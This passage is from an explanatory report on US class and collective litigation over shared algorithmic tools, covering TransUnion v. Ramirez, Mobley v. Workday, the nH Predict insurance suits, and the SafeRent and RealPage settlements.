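The comparison is strong where recruiters use the scores at their own discretion. It is much weaker where software automatically applies one calculation to everyone, because the calculation stays the same from one candidate to the next, while a supervisor's judgement can vary. If ten employers set ten different pass marks, each employer still applies one rule to everyone it screens. This argument is harder to make about products that give the same CV a different score on each attempt, as in the tests that Privacy International described,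 but a court could still examine whether a protected group gets lower scores on average.

### TransUnion v. Ramirez: a shared error in credit reports

The Supreme Court's decision in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021) shows that a shared system can give thousands of people a common claim, but most of them can still lose the right to damages. TransUnion, one of the three largest US credit reporting agencies, sold businesses a service that checked customers against a Treasury Department list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. The software compared only first and last names. If both matched, TransUnion placed an alert on the person's credit report.

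Sergio Ramirez learned about the alert in 2011, when he tried to buy a car in California. A salesman refused to sell it to him, saying his name was on a "terrorist list", so his wife bought it instead. Anyone who shared a name with someone on the list could face the same error at every business that used the service, because each check compared the same name with the same list.

An earlier individual suit had done little to fix the problem. In 2005, Sandra Jean Cortez, born in 1944, sued because TransUnion had matched her with Sandra Cortes Quintero, born in 1971. A jury awarded Cortez $50,000 for her losses and $750,000 in punitive damages, which the judge cut to $100,000. Jurors also wrote on the verdict form that TransUnion should completely revamp its practices. TransUnion started requiring exact matches and calling them "potential", but it still did not compare birth dates, as Justice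 Clarence Thomas noted in his dissent in *Ramirez*.

Ramirez sued on behalf of a class of 8,185 people. They claimed that TransUnion had failed to follow reasonable procedures to make their files accurate, as the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires. Whether the procedures were reasonable was a good common question, because TransUnion had used the same procedure for all of them and the answer did not depend on how each car dealer or bank had reacted to the alert.

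The jury awarded each member $984.22 in statutory damages, which the Act allows without proof of financial loss, and $6,353.08 in punitive damages. The total was more than $60 million. An appeals court reduced the punitive damages to $3,936.88 each, which lowered the total to about $40 million.

The Supreme Court then voted five to four to divide the class. The US Constitution limits federal courts to real disputes, so everyone who recovers damages must have standing, which requires a concrete injury and not just a breach of a statute. The parties had agreed that TransUnion sent only 1,853 members' reports to businesses during the seven months the suit covered. The Court held that these members had suffered a harm similar to defamation. It compared the other members' files to an insulting letter written and then left in a desk drawer.

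| | Members | Share of class | Damages at the reduced rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report sent to a business | 1,853 | 23% | $9.1 million |
| Report not shown to have been sent | 6,332 | 77% | $31.2 million |
| Whole class | 8,185 | 100% | $40.3 million |

The larger group also argued that they had faced a risk that TransUnion would send the alerts later. The Court replied that a serious enough risk can justify an order to prevent harm, but not damages for harm that never happened. The group also argued that TransUnion had probably sent many of their reports outside the seven months. The Court called this a serious argument, but said that the group's lawyers could have contacted members and tried to prove it.

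Ramirez also sued over how TransUnion told people about the alerts, in two separate mailings. Only he had standing for those claims, because there was no evidence that any other class member had even opened the letters. The Court did not decide whether his unusually bad experience made him an atypical representative of the class.

When employers share a hiring model, the important records are therefore those that show whether and how employers used each score. An applicant whom an employer rejected because of a score has a much clearer injury than someone whose low score no employer ever saw. A vendor's database can show who received a low score, but showing who lost an opportunity because of it may require the employers' records.

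*Supreme Court Adopts Robust View of Article III Standing Limitations in TransUnion* (2021), a Class Defense Blog post by defence lawyers, notes that the Court left open whether class members must show standing before certification. The Court agreed to consider a related question in *Labcorp v. Davis*, a case about check-in kiosks that blind patients could not use, but dismissed the case in June 2025 without answering the question. Even if members can prove standing later, a judge may refuse to certify a damages class when finding the injured members would take thousands of separate inquiries.

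### Suing the vendor or the deployers

A suit against the vendor can cover applicants to many employers. One defendant then has to produce the model, its test results and the stored scores, and one expert can examine them. Only a suit this broad is likely to reveal that the same people were failing at several employers. The vendor will argue that its customers made the decisions.

A suit against a single employer avoids a dispute over whether discrimination law covers the defendant, because the law clearly applies to employers. The class is also more uniform, since its members all faced the same model settings and the same human review process. But the plaintiffs must get information about the model from a vendor that may not be a party, and a victory does not bind the vendor's other customers. Applicants to small employers may never find a lawyer. Separate suits against many employers could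 also produce conflicting findings about the same model.

Federal employment discrimination law was not written with software vendors in mind, so applicants need a legal theory that reaches them. They have several to choose from:

- The vendor may be the employer's agent. The main federal statutes on discrimination by age, race and sex include agents in their definition of an employer. If an employer lets software reject applicants, it has arguably handed part of its hiring role to the vendor. *Mobley* is proceeding on this theory.
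- The vendor may be an employment agency, which the statutes define as a business that regularly finds workers for employers. This fits a service that recommends new candidates better than one that only scores people who have already applied.
- The vendor may have interfered with access to a job elsewhere. In *Sibley Memorial Hospital v. Wilson* (1973), a federal appeals court let a male nurse sue a hospital that had allegedly kept him from working for female patients, although the patients would have been his employers. Courts differ on how far this theory extends.
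- State law may apply directly. In *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks* (2023), California's Supreme Court held that a business with at least five employees can be liable under the state's discrimination law for regulated work it does as an employer's agent. The defendant in that case had screened job applicants by asking them intrusive questions about their health.

Agency and commonality depend on many of the same facts. The more the software decides without the employer, rather than leaving the real decisions to recruiters, the easier it is to argue that the vendor is an agent and its model a common practice. A vendor's contracts and services may also differ between customers, so it could be an agent for some but not others.

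The Fair Credit Reporting Act places duties directly on the company that compiles a report, regardless of what the buyer decides, so the plaintiffs in Ramirez did not need any of these theories.

### Using machine learning to decide individual claims

A class can prove that a model is faulty and still fail because too many individual questions remain. The plaintiffs in *Wal-Mart* wanted the court to decide a random sample of claims and apply the average result to everyone else. Suppose 3,000 of 10,000 members have valid claims worth $10,000 each. If the sample is accurate, every member receives $3,000. The defendant pays the correct total of $30 million, but every member gets the wrong amount. The Supreme Court called this method "Trial by Formula" and rejected it.

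Salib proposes a method that tries to identify the valid claims:

1. A jury decides the individual questions for a random sample of members.
2. Experts train an algorithm on the evidence in those cases and the jury's answers.
3. The algorithm predicts what the jury would have decided for everyone else.

In the example, if an algorithm classified 90% of valid claims and 90% of invalid ones correctly, 2,700 people who deserved payment would get it, and so would 700 who did not. Another 300 who deserved payment would get nothing. So 1,000 members would get the wrong amount instead of all 10,000, although the defendant would now pay $34 million.

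Salib argues that the Supreme Court's decisions make most sense as a demand for accuracy about each person. On this reading, the Court rejected Wal-Mart's sampling plan because it could not separate valid claims from invalid ones, and an algorithm that can do so should be acceptable. But the Court itself said that Wal-Mart was entitled to an individual decision on each employee's back pay, and a judge might not accept a prediction of a jury's decision as a substitute. In a weaker version of Salib's plan, either side could challenge the algorithm's answer in a particular case. This would better protect the right to an individual decision, but many challenges would bring back the cost that the method is meant to avoid.

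Training data could also be scarce. Courts that previously used sampling decided between 13 and 2,000 claims, and 13 would be far too few to train a reliable algorithm. The algorithm could also repeat the original problem by making the same error about every claimant with a particular unusual career history. Salib expects the safeguards of a trial to keep bias out of the training data, but they would not add examples missing from the sample.

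A court may have a simpler option if software made the original decisions and the vendor kept the inputs and the model. An expert could then correct the fault and run the applications again, which nobody can do with a supervisor's decisions from ten years ago. The researchers did something similar when they ran stored pymetrics results through other employers' models. A rerun would show who would have passed the screening, but not who would have got the job.

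### Certifying a single issue

Rule 23(c)(4) lets a court certify a class for particular issues only. In a hiring case, the court could decide for the whole class whether a model has an unlawful disparate impact and leave each applicant's losses for later. The decision would bind everyone, even if the vendor won.

In *McReynolds v. Merrill Lynch* (2012), the federal appeals court in Chicago let about 700 Black brokers sue together over company policies on how brokers formed teams and how the firm shared out clients' accounts. Local managers had some discretion, but only within these company-wide rules. The court let the class seek a decision on whether the rules had a disparate impact, and left individual losses to separate proceedings. Its reasoning helps job applicants to employers that used the same model but could choose some of its settings.

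Courts disagree about when Rule 23(c)(4) allows issue classes. Some require common questions to predominate in the whole case, which makes the rule much less useful. Others require common questions to predominate only within the chosen issue.

The brokers could also afford to continue alone because each had a large amount at stake, whereas an applicant who missed one interview usually does not have that much at stake. After a victory on the common issue, many applicants would need a settlement or a cheap way to prove their losses. The class could instead seek an order under Rule 23(b)(2) requiring the vendor to change its model, and the court would not have to find separately that common issues predominate. But such an order mainly helps future applicants, and after *Wal-Mart* the class cannot simply add individual claims for back pay to its request.

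## What has Mobley v. Workday brought to light so far?

*Mobley v. Workday* has brought out some facts about how Workday's screening features work and who uses them, but no court has found any of those features biased. Rita Lin, the federal judge hearing the case in San Francisco, has so far ruled mainly on whether the conduct the applicants allege would be illegal. She will hear arguments about the evidence on 9 March 2027.

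### The complaint and the vendor's role

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's screening tools and was rejected every time. Some rejections arrived within hours, according to *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate* (Columbus' BIN 1230, 2026), which relays a Reuters report. The plaintiffs take this as a sign that no person read those applications. Mobley's CV also lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college, which software could use to infer his race.

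An applicant can be rejected 100 times in a row without any bias. The plaintiffs cite a Workday witness who testified that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday Recruiting in 2024 and made more than 27 million job offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. If each application independently had that average chance, about one person in 2,700 would be rejected 100 times in a row. But if Mobley applied for jobs where only 2% of applications led to an offer, his chance of being rejected all 100 times would be 13%.

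The court dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024 but allowed him to rewrite it, according to Proskauer's *Judge Grants Workday, Inc.'s Motion to Dismiss* (2024). In July 2024, Judge Lin let part of the new complaint proceed. She rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing in the complaint showed that it recruited candidates. But she accepted that Workday could be its customers' agent, since employers had allegedly handed it part of their job of rejecting and advancing candidates, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026). She rejected the claim that Workday meant its tools to discriminate, which left the disparate impact claims.

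Under the agency theory, the maker of spreadsheet software is not responsible if an employer uses it to sort applicants by age and ignores the oldest. Judge Lin treated Workday differently because its software allegedly went beyond applying the employer's criteria and took part in the decision by recommending some applicants and rejecting others. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reports that the EEOC had supported Mobley in this dispute, citing since-deleted guidance on AI and adverse impact.

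At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. The ruling therefore means that Workday could be liable as an agent, but it does not decide whether Workday acted as one for any employer.

### One policy across many employers

Four other applicants over 40 joined Mobley, each reporting hundreds of applications and almost no interviews. They asked the court to let them notify everyone aged 40 or over who had applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 without getting a recommendation from its software. Judge Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California agreed on 16 May 2025 in the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*.

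The judge found that the applicants had plausibly described a single policy, the use of Workday's AI recommendation system to score, sort, rank or screen people. Whether that system disadvantages people over 40 is the same question for every applicant, whichever employer they applied to. Workday raised three objections.

Workday first argued that it makes no recommendations, so the proposed group had no members. But it had already told the plaintiffs how one feature, Candidate Skills Match, works. The software extracts skills from the job posting and the application, compares them, and reports the match to the employer as strong, good, fair or low. Judge Lin thought a "low" rating could count as a refusal to recommend someone, even if a person at the employer made the final decision. She did not decide whether "fair" or "good" would count too.

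Workday's second objection was that employers choose whether to use its AI features, and that the effects could vary between them. The definition of the group dealt with the choice. An applicant belongs only if all of the following are true:

1. Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application.
2. The result was not a recommendation to hire.
3. The employer received that result, or Workday rejected the application automatically.

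Anyone whose employer had left the AI features off was therefore outside the group from the start. Judge Lin addressed varying effects by pointing to a case about promotions at Costco. The company's expert had found no evidence of sex discrimination in some regions, but the court still accepted nationwide statistics because Costco's promotion practices were set by top management. Similarly, Workday's system could disadvantage older applicants overall even if it had no such effect at some employers.

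That reasoning could also work against the applicants, because overall figures can look acceptable even when a minority of employers have large gaps, as happened in the pymetrics data.

Finally, Workday argued that the applicants differed too much in their qualifications, number of applications and success. Judge Lin replied that the alleged injury was having to compete on unequal terms. An applicant who would have been rejected anyway can suffer that injury and ask the court to stop the practice. Qualifications may matter for damages, so she suggested that a trial could first decide whether Workday was liable and then what each applicant had lost.

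The applicants needed only substantial allegations to get this far. Workday had asked for a heavier burden because the two sides had already begun exchanging evidence. Judge Lin refused, partly because a company could gain from that rule by withholding evidence. A Workday spokesperson told KEYT that the order relied on "allegations, not evidence", which is fair at this stage. Judge Lin expressly left Workday free to show later that its system does not work in a unified way.

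### How applicants joined

Judge Lin had first hoped to send notice directly to the people affected. Workday hosts the applicants' data, and its contracts generally bar it from looking at the data but make an exception for court orders. By August 2025, the plan was instead for the plaintiffs to pay for advertisements on social media. No notice would appear on Workday's platform, where applicants would have been more likely to see it.

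The two sides also disagreed about which of Workday's customers to include. Workday wanted to include only people whom Candidate Skills Match had assessed. According to People Matters, it argued that HiredScore, which it had bought in 2024, offered a separate product on separate technology. The court's plan still included employers that used the HiredScore features Spotlight and Fetch.

Workday also objected to revealing its general customer list, which applicants could have seen if they had picked employers' names from a menu. In the *Notice of Tentative Ruling* (2025) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Judge Lin accepted that disclosure might harm the company. Under the tentative ruling, applicants would have to type in the names instead, and Workday would pay for the extra work of matching them.

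Two days later, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Re Opt-In Plan* (2025) set out three stages:

1. Applicants filled in an online form, listing the employers they had applied to through Workday since September 2020.
2. An independent administrator checked those names against Workday's list of employers that had used Candidate Skills Match, Spotlight or Fetch. People with a match could join.
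3. The lawyers would then ask the employers whether Workday's AI had recommended each person who joined.

Under the plan, applicants had to remember where they had applied over about five years and accept that those employers would learn their names, which may have put off people who still hoped to work for one of them. Passing the second stage showed only that an employer had used an AI feature at some point. Before final certification, the plaintiffs would still have to show that the software had not recommended the people in the group.

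The deadline to join was in March 2026, and more than 15,000 people have joined. Callaham's *Hiring Discrimination Lawsuit Claiming Ageism* had suggested that the case could become the largest collective action in US history, and Workday had warned of hundreds of millions of potential plaintiffs. Even if only 10 million people were eligible, about 0.15% of them joined.

### The 2026 rulings on age and California law

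Workday also argued that job applicants cannot bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law. The relevant provision forbids employers to classify their employees in ways that deprive "any individual" of opportunities or harm that person's "status as an employee" because of age. Two federal appeals courts, in *Villarreal v. R.J. Reynolds* (2016) and *Kleber v. CareFusion* (2019), had read the provision as protecting only people who already work for the employer. Those decisions do not bind courts in California, and Judge Lin let the applicants' claims proceed.

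In July 2026 the judge refused to let Workday appeal immediately because doing so would not advance the litigation, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Workday can raise the question again after a final judgment. If it won, the federal age claims of all 15,000 people would fail because they are all suing as applicants, regardless of what the evidence showed about the software. The race, sex and disability claims rest on other laws.

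In June 2026, Workday also failed to get the claims under California law thrown out. It had argued that the state's civil rights laws did not apply, although its headquarters are in California. Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says* reports that Judge Lin called this argument "odd" at a hearing because it seemed to expose Workday to the laws of every state and of other countries instead. The ruling could matter for the older applicants who never opted in, because a claim under state law can go forward as a class action.

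After the June ruling, ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* reported that a court would hear the case as a class action, but the judge had not yet certified a class. Duane Morris, a law firm that defends employers, describes the June decision as a ruling on Workday's motion to dismiss, not a final ruling on the merits.

### The plaintiffs' class motion

On 14 September 2026, the plaintiffs asked Judge Lin to certify nationwide classes for claims of discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. Members of a damages class would not have to opt in.

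The plaintiffs allege that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' current staff to teach it what a desirable applicant looks like. If an employer's staff are mostly young or mostly white, the software could learn to favour applicants who resemble them. The pymetrics models did learn from each client's employees, so the mechanism is plausible. Workday denies that its features work this way. It told Fortune (2025) that they compare the qualifications in an application with those the employer has asked for, and that it does not train them to use or identify race, age or disability.

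That statement does not settle a disparate impact claim. Software that ignores age can still give older people lower scores if, for example, it gives less credit for skills described in dated terms. But the plaintiffs' theory makes it harder for them to show a uniform practice. If each employer's staff shaped its recommendations, the software might disadvantage older applicants at a company with young employees and favour them at a company with older ones. Workday's account, in which the software makes the same kind of comparison for everyone, sounds more like a uniform practice. In 2025 Judge Lin thought that evidence common to the whole group could show how far employers' preferences drove any disparity, but she had not yet seen that evidence.

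To win on disparate impact, the plaintiffs must prove a significant difference between groups, identify the practice responsible and show that it caused the difference. They could start with selection rates for applicants the software had scored, but Columbus' BIN 1230 gives none in its account of the motion.

### Workday's answer

Workday responded on 10 November 2026 with two filings, which Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes. In one, Workday opposes the proposed classes, and in the other, it asks Judge Lin to break up the age collective. Workday argues that it only supplies software and that its customers made the hiring decisions at issue.

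Its first argument is that the plaintiffs have combined three different features into one system:

| Feature | What it does | How it could disadvantage someone |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate Skills Match | Compares a CV with a job posting | The employer sees a low rating |
| Spotlight | Measures how well an application matches a vacancy | The employer sees a poor match |
| Fetch | Finds past applicants for recruiters to consider | The recruiter never sees the person |

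Workday says that two companies built these features and trained them on different data, and that each customer decides which to switch on and how to configure them. This is a serious objection to treating everyone as the victim of one policy. Evidence that Candidate Skills Match marks down older people would reveal little about Fetch, which doesn't reject applications. The objection is weaker against a separate class for each feature, provided the feature assesses people in the same way for every customer.

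Workday also argues that each employer's recruiters and hiring managers decide whom to reject, so a court would have to examine each job separately to determine whether Workday acted as an agent.

Workday says that the people who signed the plaintiffs' declarations had applied to 112 employers that had enabled one of the three features and to nearly 500 that had not. They reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from both groups. By that count, about four in five of these employers were not using the software that the plaintiffs blame, and long lists of rejections do not show that it was responsible.

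But similar lists do not show that the software was harmless either. Suppose the feature halves older applicants' chances of getting an interview, from 6% per application to 3%. Someone who sent 100 applications to employers without the feature and 100 to employers using it would still report about 94 failures from the first group and 97 from the second, which look much the same in a declaration. A useful comparison would need interview rates for older and younger applicants to similar jobs, ideally at the same employers before and after they switched the feature on.

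The plaintiffs do not have such a comparison for age. According to Workday, the data the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages, and their expert did not analyse age. In 2025, Judge Lin had expected that graduation years or work experience could often serve as a substitute. These are imperfect, because people who graduate late look younger than they are. If half the applicants are over 40 and the substitute misclassifies 10% of each group, a real gap of 10 percentage points in pass rates would appear as 8 points. An analysis of a large dataset could still detect a gap of that size.

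Workday adds that the plaintiffs' expert declined to give an opinion on causation. Causation is one of the three things the plaintiffs must eventually prove, and the gap affects more than the age claim. Even a large difference in selection rates between Black and white applicants could come from an employer's own settings or from who applied. To get a class certified, the plaintiffs must show how one body of evidence could settle causation for everyone in the class, though they don't have to prove it conclusively at that stage.

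Finally, Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the overwhelming majority of the 15,000 people in the age collective, and that none of them has shown an injury traceable to Workday. An employer can appear on Workday's list without having used a feature for every vacancy. The third stage of the opt-in plan was meant to fill this gap with employers' records. Missing records would count against the plaintiffs, who carry the burden of proof, but would not show that the software did not assess these people.

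### Disclosure and proof

Much of what the public knows comes from Workday's statements in court. The table lists these disclosures alongside the questions the judge has yet to decide.

| Subject | What Workday has disclosed | What nobody has yet proved |
|---|---|---|
| The ratings | Candidate Skills Match reports matches from "strong" to "low" | That protected groups get lower ratings because of a flaw in the software |
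| Who got a rating | Workday can see which customers enabled AI features and, with a customer's consent, look up an applicant's Candidate Skills Match score | Which people in the collective the software assessed, and how |
| The effect of a rating | Customers can use the features or ignore them | How often a poor rating led to a rejection |
| Responsibility | Workday hosts the data and supplies the features | That Workday acted as an agent for any particular employer |

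The most useful disclosure is probably that stored scores exist. An expert with access to them could study what the software did across many employers instead of relying on applicants' memories. But the public record still contains no figures on how often any of the three features rated older, Black, female or disabled applicants poorly.

The case has also moved away from some of its original targets. Mobley's complaint challenged the Workday Assessment Connector, which he linked to pymetrics and alleged had learned employers' dislike of protected groups. Workday replied that the connector only gives employers access to other companies' AI. According to the November filings, the plaintiffs challenge three other features, so the pymetrics records are not direct evidence about those features.

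Neither the court's orders nor Bot Mutiny's account of the filings describes any of the three features as using a foundation model. They still could, since software that extracts skills from text could use a language model, and suitable ones existed before 2020. The plaintiffs have identified a shared vendor and shared features, but nothing in the case so far concerns the errors of a model that competing vendors also use.

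Judge Lin can accept part of the case and reject the rest in March 2027. She could certify a class for one feature and not the others, or keep the age collective but remove people with no record of a score. If she breaks up the collective, its members could still sue individually, though few would have enough at stake to justify paying for their own expert.

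## What have other US group claims over shared software achieved?

Other group claims over shared software have led to settlements, but not to a ruling that a shared model was wrong. The tenant-screening company SafeRent paid renters and stopped scoring some of them, and landlords that used RealPage's rent-pricing software agreed to pay more than $141 million. Two suits over nH Predict, a tool that UnitedHealth and Humana allegedly used to cut off care, have run for three years without a decision on class certification. A 2026 suit against Eightfold AI, which sells hiring software, does not depend on whether the software made errors.

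### One tool, two insurers

nH Predict estimates how many days of nursing or rehabilitation care a patient will need after a hospital stay. It comes from naviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth that also served Humana. Both insurers sell Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to the US government's own health insurance for older people. According to the plaintiffs, the tool compares a patient's diagnoses, age, living situation and physical function with those of similar earlier patients. Its database covers about six million people, according to Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New*.

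The lead plaintiff against UnitedHealth is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle at 91. Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, writes that UnitedHealth covered about 19 days of rehabilitation and that Lokken's family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The estate and other members sued UnitedHealth and naviHealth in Minnesota in November 2023. A month later, the same legal team sued Humana, as Healthcare Dive reported. That case is in Kentucky and naviHealth is not a defendant, so the plaintiffs have to seek its documents by subpoena. According to the parties' *Joint Status Report* (2026), naviHealth responded with objections in April 2026, and three of its former employees handed over documents in May.

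A Medicare Advantage member has one insurer at a time, so the two insurers could not both refuse the same stay. But a flaw in the tool would affect similar patients at both companies. For example, if the tool underestimated recovery times after a rare complication, a patient with that complication would gain nothing by switching between the two.

The public evidence about the tool's accuracy is weak. The often-quoted "90% error rate" comes from the complaint against UnitedHealth, which alleges that patients won about 90% of their appeals but only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 10,000 denials, that would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals, with no information about the other 9,980. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the true error rate could be much lower. Appeals also often succeed across the industry. Potter reports that in 2023 patients appealed about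 12% of all Medicare Advantage denials and more than 80% of those appeals succeeded.

Both insurers dispute that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. When the plaintiffs asked who had developed the tool, UnitedHealth objected that the question rested on the "faulty premise" that it uses nH Predict to decide coverage. In the *Rule 26(f) Joint Status Report and Proposed Discovery Plan* (2025), Humana denied using the tool for adverse decisions. The plaintiffs' best evidence to the contrary is a 2023 target for staff. Potter cites internal naviHealth documents that required employees to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the projected days, with possible discipline for those who missed the target. On a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to an average, staff could offset long stays with short ones, but they would still have little room to depart from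 the tool's projections overall.

### Suing over a promise instead of a prediction

Patients who dispute a Medicare denial must normally go through several levels of administrative appeal before they can sue. Federal law also overrides state-law claims that would regulate matters covered by Medicare's standards. A suit arguing that nH Predict wrongly ended someone's care would face both obstacles.

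The plaintiffs kept part of their case alive by suing over how the insurers made decisions. UnitedHealth's plan documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide insurance claims. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), Judge John Tunheim let two legal claims proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. A court can decide both just by comparing what UnitedHealth did with what its documents promised.

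Six months later, Judge Rebecca Grady Jennings of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky applied the same reasoning against Humana in a *Memorandum Opinion & Order*. She also excused the plaintiffs from finishing their appeals for any claim that would otherwise require it. One plaintiff, Sharon Merkley, alleges that Humana denied the same care seven times in 30 days, each time after she had won an appeal. The plaintiffs also allege that Humana pays most claims that reach a judge within the appeals system, so that no case gets far enough for a court to review. The court has not yet tested these allegations.

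The two judges ruled differently on a claim for unjust enrichment, which asks a company to return money it should not have kept. Tunheim dismissed it because the Minnesota plaintiffs had tied it to medical payments that Medicare law already governs. Jennings allowed it because the Kentucky plaintiffs had tied it to premiums for a service they did not receive. She also let a fraud claim proceed, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Class Action Against Humana Gets Federal Judge’s Go-Ahead* (2025). The two insurers' members therefore have different claims over the same tool, partly because their lawyers worded the complaints differently.

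The contract theory makes a class easier to certify because the promise was similar for everyone who bought a plan, whereas whether a particular patient needed another week of care is an individual medical question. The Kentucky plaintiffs bring their contract claims for all purchasers of Humana's Medicare Advantage product, including people who never asked for care. A court could find for all of them without deciding whether nH Predict ever made a wrong prediction.

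It also changes what members can recover. In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the Minnesota plaintiffs describe their main measure of damages as the extra premium members paid for human review. If a million members each overpaid by $5 a month, they would together recover $60 million for one year, but a family that had paid for months in a nursing home would get the same $60 as someone who was never ill. The plaintiffs have proposed compensation for the breach itself as an alternative, which could come closer to the real losses but would probably bring back the individual questions.

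UnitedHealth has since raised a defence against the premium theory, the filed-rate doctrine. Under this doctrine, courts generally do not award damages that would in effect change a price filed with a regulator, and Medicare Advantage insurers submit their bids to the federal agency that runs Medicare. The plaintiffs objected that UnitedHealth had known of their theory since 2023 and had waited too long. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins let the company add the defence on 1 September 2026 (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026), but she has not decided whether it is valid.

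### What UnitedHealth must disclose

UnitedHealth wanted to start with the narrow question of whether it had used nH Predict in place of doctors for the few named plaintiffs. If it had not, it could have asked for judgment before anyone examined its wider practice. Judge Elkins refused to divide the case this way. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) of 9 March, she then set out what the company had to hand over.

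| Subject | UnitedHealth must disclose | UnitedHealth may withhold |
|---|---|---|
| The tool | How it works, its goals, who developed it, and whether they meant it to replace doctors' decisions | Its data, rules, source code and underlying medical guidelines |
| Staff | Evaluations, pay and discipline of coordinators and medical directors who recommend care | Disciplinary records of all other naviHealth employees |
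| Money | Expected savings on care after hospital stays, including those behind the purchase of naviHealth | The companies' overall revenue, profits and value |
| Oversight | Records of its AI Review Board and of government investigations into AI in these claims | Internal investigations of its other algorithms |
| Facilities | Policies for skilled nursing facilities since 2017 | Policies for two other types of facility, where it does not use the tool |

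For anyone studying shared errors, the most important exclusion is the source code and data in the first row. The case got past Medicare law on the theory that UnitedHealth broke a promise about who decides, and Elkins reasoned that the code and data have no bearing on whether it kept that promise. Without them, an expert cannot rerun old cases to find which patients the tool misjudged, or test whether Humana's members with the same conditions had the same problem.

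Comparisons over time may still be possible, because UnitedHealth must produce records from before it began using the tool in July 2019. Elkins cited a US Senate investigation that found the insurer's denial rate for care after hospital stays more than doubled once it started using naviHealth and nH Predict. That increase could have come from the tool, from naviHealth's staff or from pressure to save money. The training materials and staff targets should help separate these explanations.

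Little of the material from discovery is public so far, because it goes to the opposing lawyers and outsiders usually see it only if someone files it in court. The judge gave UnitedHealth an extra month, until 29 April 2026, to hand over records after the company described how hard it was to collect those "going back nearly nine years", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*. Humana had delivered documents to the plaintiffs 14 times by July.

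Neither court has certified a class. The Kentucky plaintiffs' motion for certification was due on 15 October 2026. Humana has until 13 January 2027 to respond (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky, *Order*, 2026). In the UnitedHealth case, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for the motion and an earliest trial date of about 6 December 2027. Those dates may have changed, since Elkins later extended the plaintiffs' deadline for expert evidence and asked both sides to propose new dates for other steps.

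Even a complete victory over UnitedHealth would not bind Humana. The Kentucky plaintiffs would have to prove separately what Humana promised and how its employees used the tool.

### A settlement that removed a score

In *Louis v. SafeRent*, renters sued the vendor, SafeRent, which gave landlords a score for each rental applicant. Landlords could set their own pass marks. Mary Louis, a Black woman with a housing voucher, applied for a flat in Massachusetts in 2021. The company managing the building turned her down because of her score and told her it did not accept appeals.

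Louis and another renter sued in 2022. They alleged that the score relied heavily on credit history and ignored vouchers, through which a public body pays much of the tenant's rent. A tenant's old debts are less useful for predicting whether the landlord will receive the rent when a public body pays most of it. Black and Hispanic renters have lower credit scores on average, so the plaintiffs argued that the score had an unlawful disparate impact on those who used vouchers.

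SafeRent, like Workday, argued that its customers made the decisions. In July 2023, a federal judge in Boston let the housing discrimination claims proceed anyway. Federal housing law covers more than landlords, so the renters did not need to show that SafeRent was its customers' agent or had a similar role.

The court approved a settlement in November 2024. SafeRent agreed to pay about $2.3 million, including lawyers' fees, and denied wrongdoing. For five years, it also cannot give landlords anywhere in the United States a score for applicants with vouchers unless independent experts have validated the score. The payments went to renters in Massachusetts, so the change in practice affects many more people than the money does.

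Landlords still receive the background information on applicants with vouchers, but they have to judge them without a common score. This should make their decisions less correlated, unless they all react to the same debts in the same way. Applicants without vouchers still get scores, and the case ended before anyone had tested in public how often those scores are wrong.

### When sharing is itself the alleged wrong

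RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords, many of whom compete with one another. Renters began suing RealPage and its customers in 2022, alleging that landlords gave the software confidential data on their rents and leases and then followed its recommendations. A landlord with empty apartments might normally cut the rent to win tenants from a rival. But if both landlords use the same software, and it has data on what each charges, it can recommend that neither of them lower their rents.

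Antitrust law forbids competitors to agree on conduct that unreasonably restrains competition, and the renters argue that joining a common pricing system amounted to such an agreement. Their claim can succeed even if none of the software's predictions were wrong, because using the same software is part of the alleged violation. In hiring, shared software is only a possible cause of a violation, since employers can buy the same product without any agreement between them.

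In 2023 a federal judicial panel also sent the renters' suits from around the country to a single judge in Nashville for pretrial work, a procedure called multidistrict litigation. One round of discovery could then serve claims against dozens of landlords, an advantage the plaintiffs suing over nH Predict do not have. In December 2023 the judge let the main claims proceed but declined to treat the arrangement as automatically illegal, so the renters would have to show that it harmed competition on balance.

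By October 2025, 26 property companies had agreed to pay more than $141 million in total, including $50 million from Greystar, the largest US landlord. The companies denied wrongdoing but agreed to stop giving RealPage non-public data for its pricing software.

The US Justice Department, which had brought its own case, announced a proposed settlement with RealPage in November 2025. It carried no fine but would change the software in several ways:

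- RealPage could not use competitors' non-public data when it calculates a rent.
- It could train its models on such data only if the data were at least 12 months old.
- It would have to remove or redesign features that held back price cuts or aligned rents between competing users.
- A court-appointed monitor would check that it complied.

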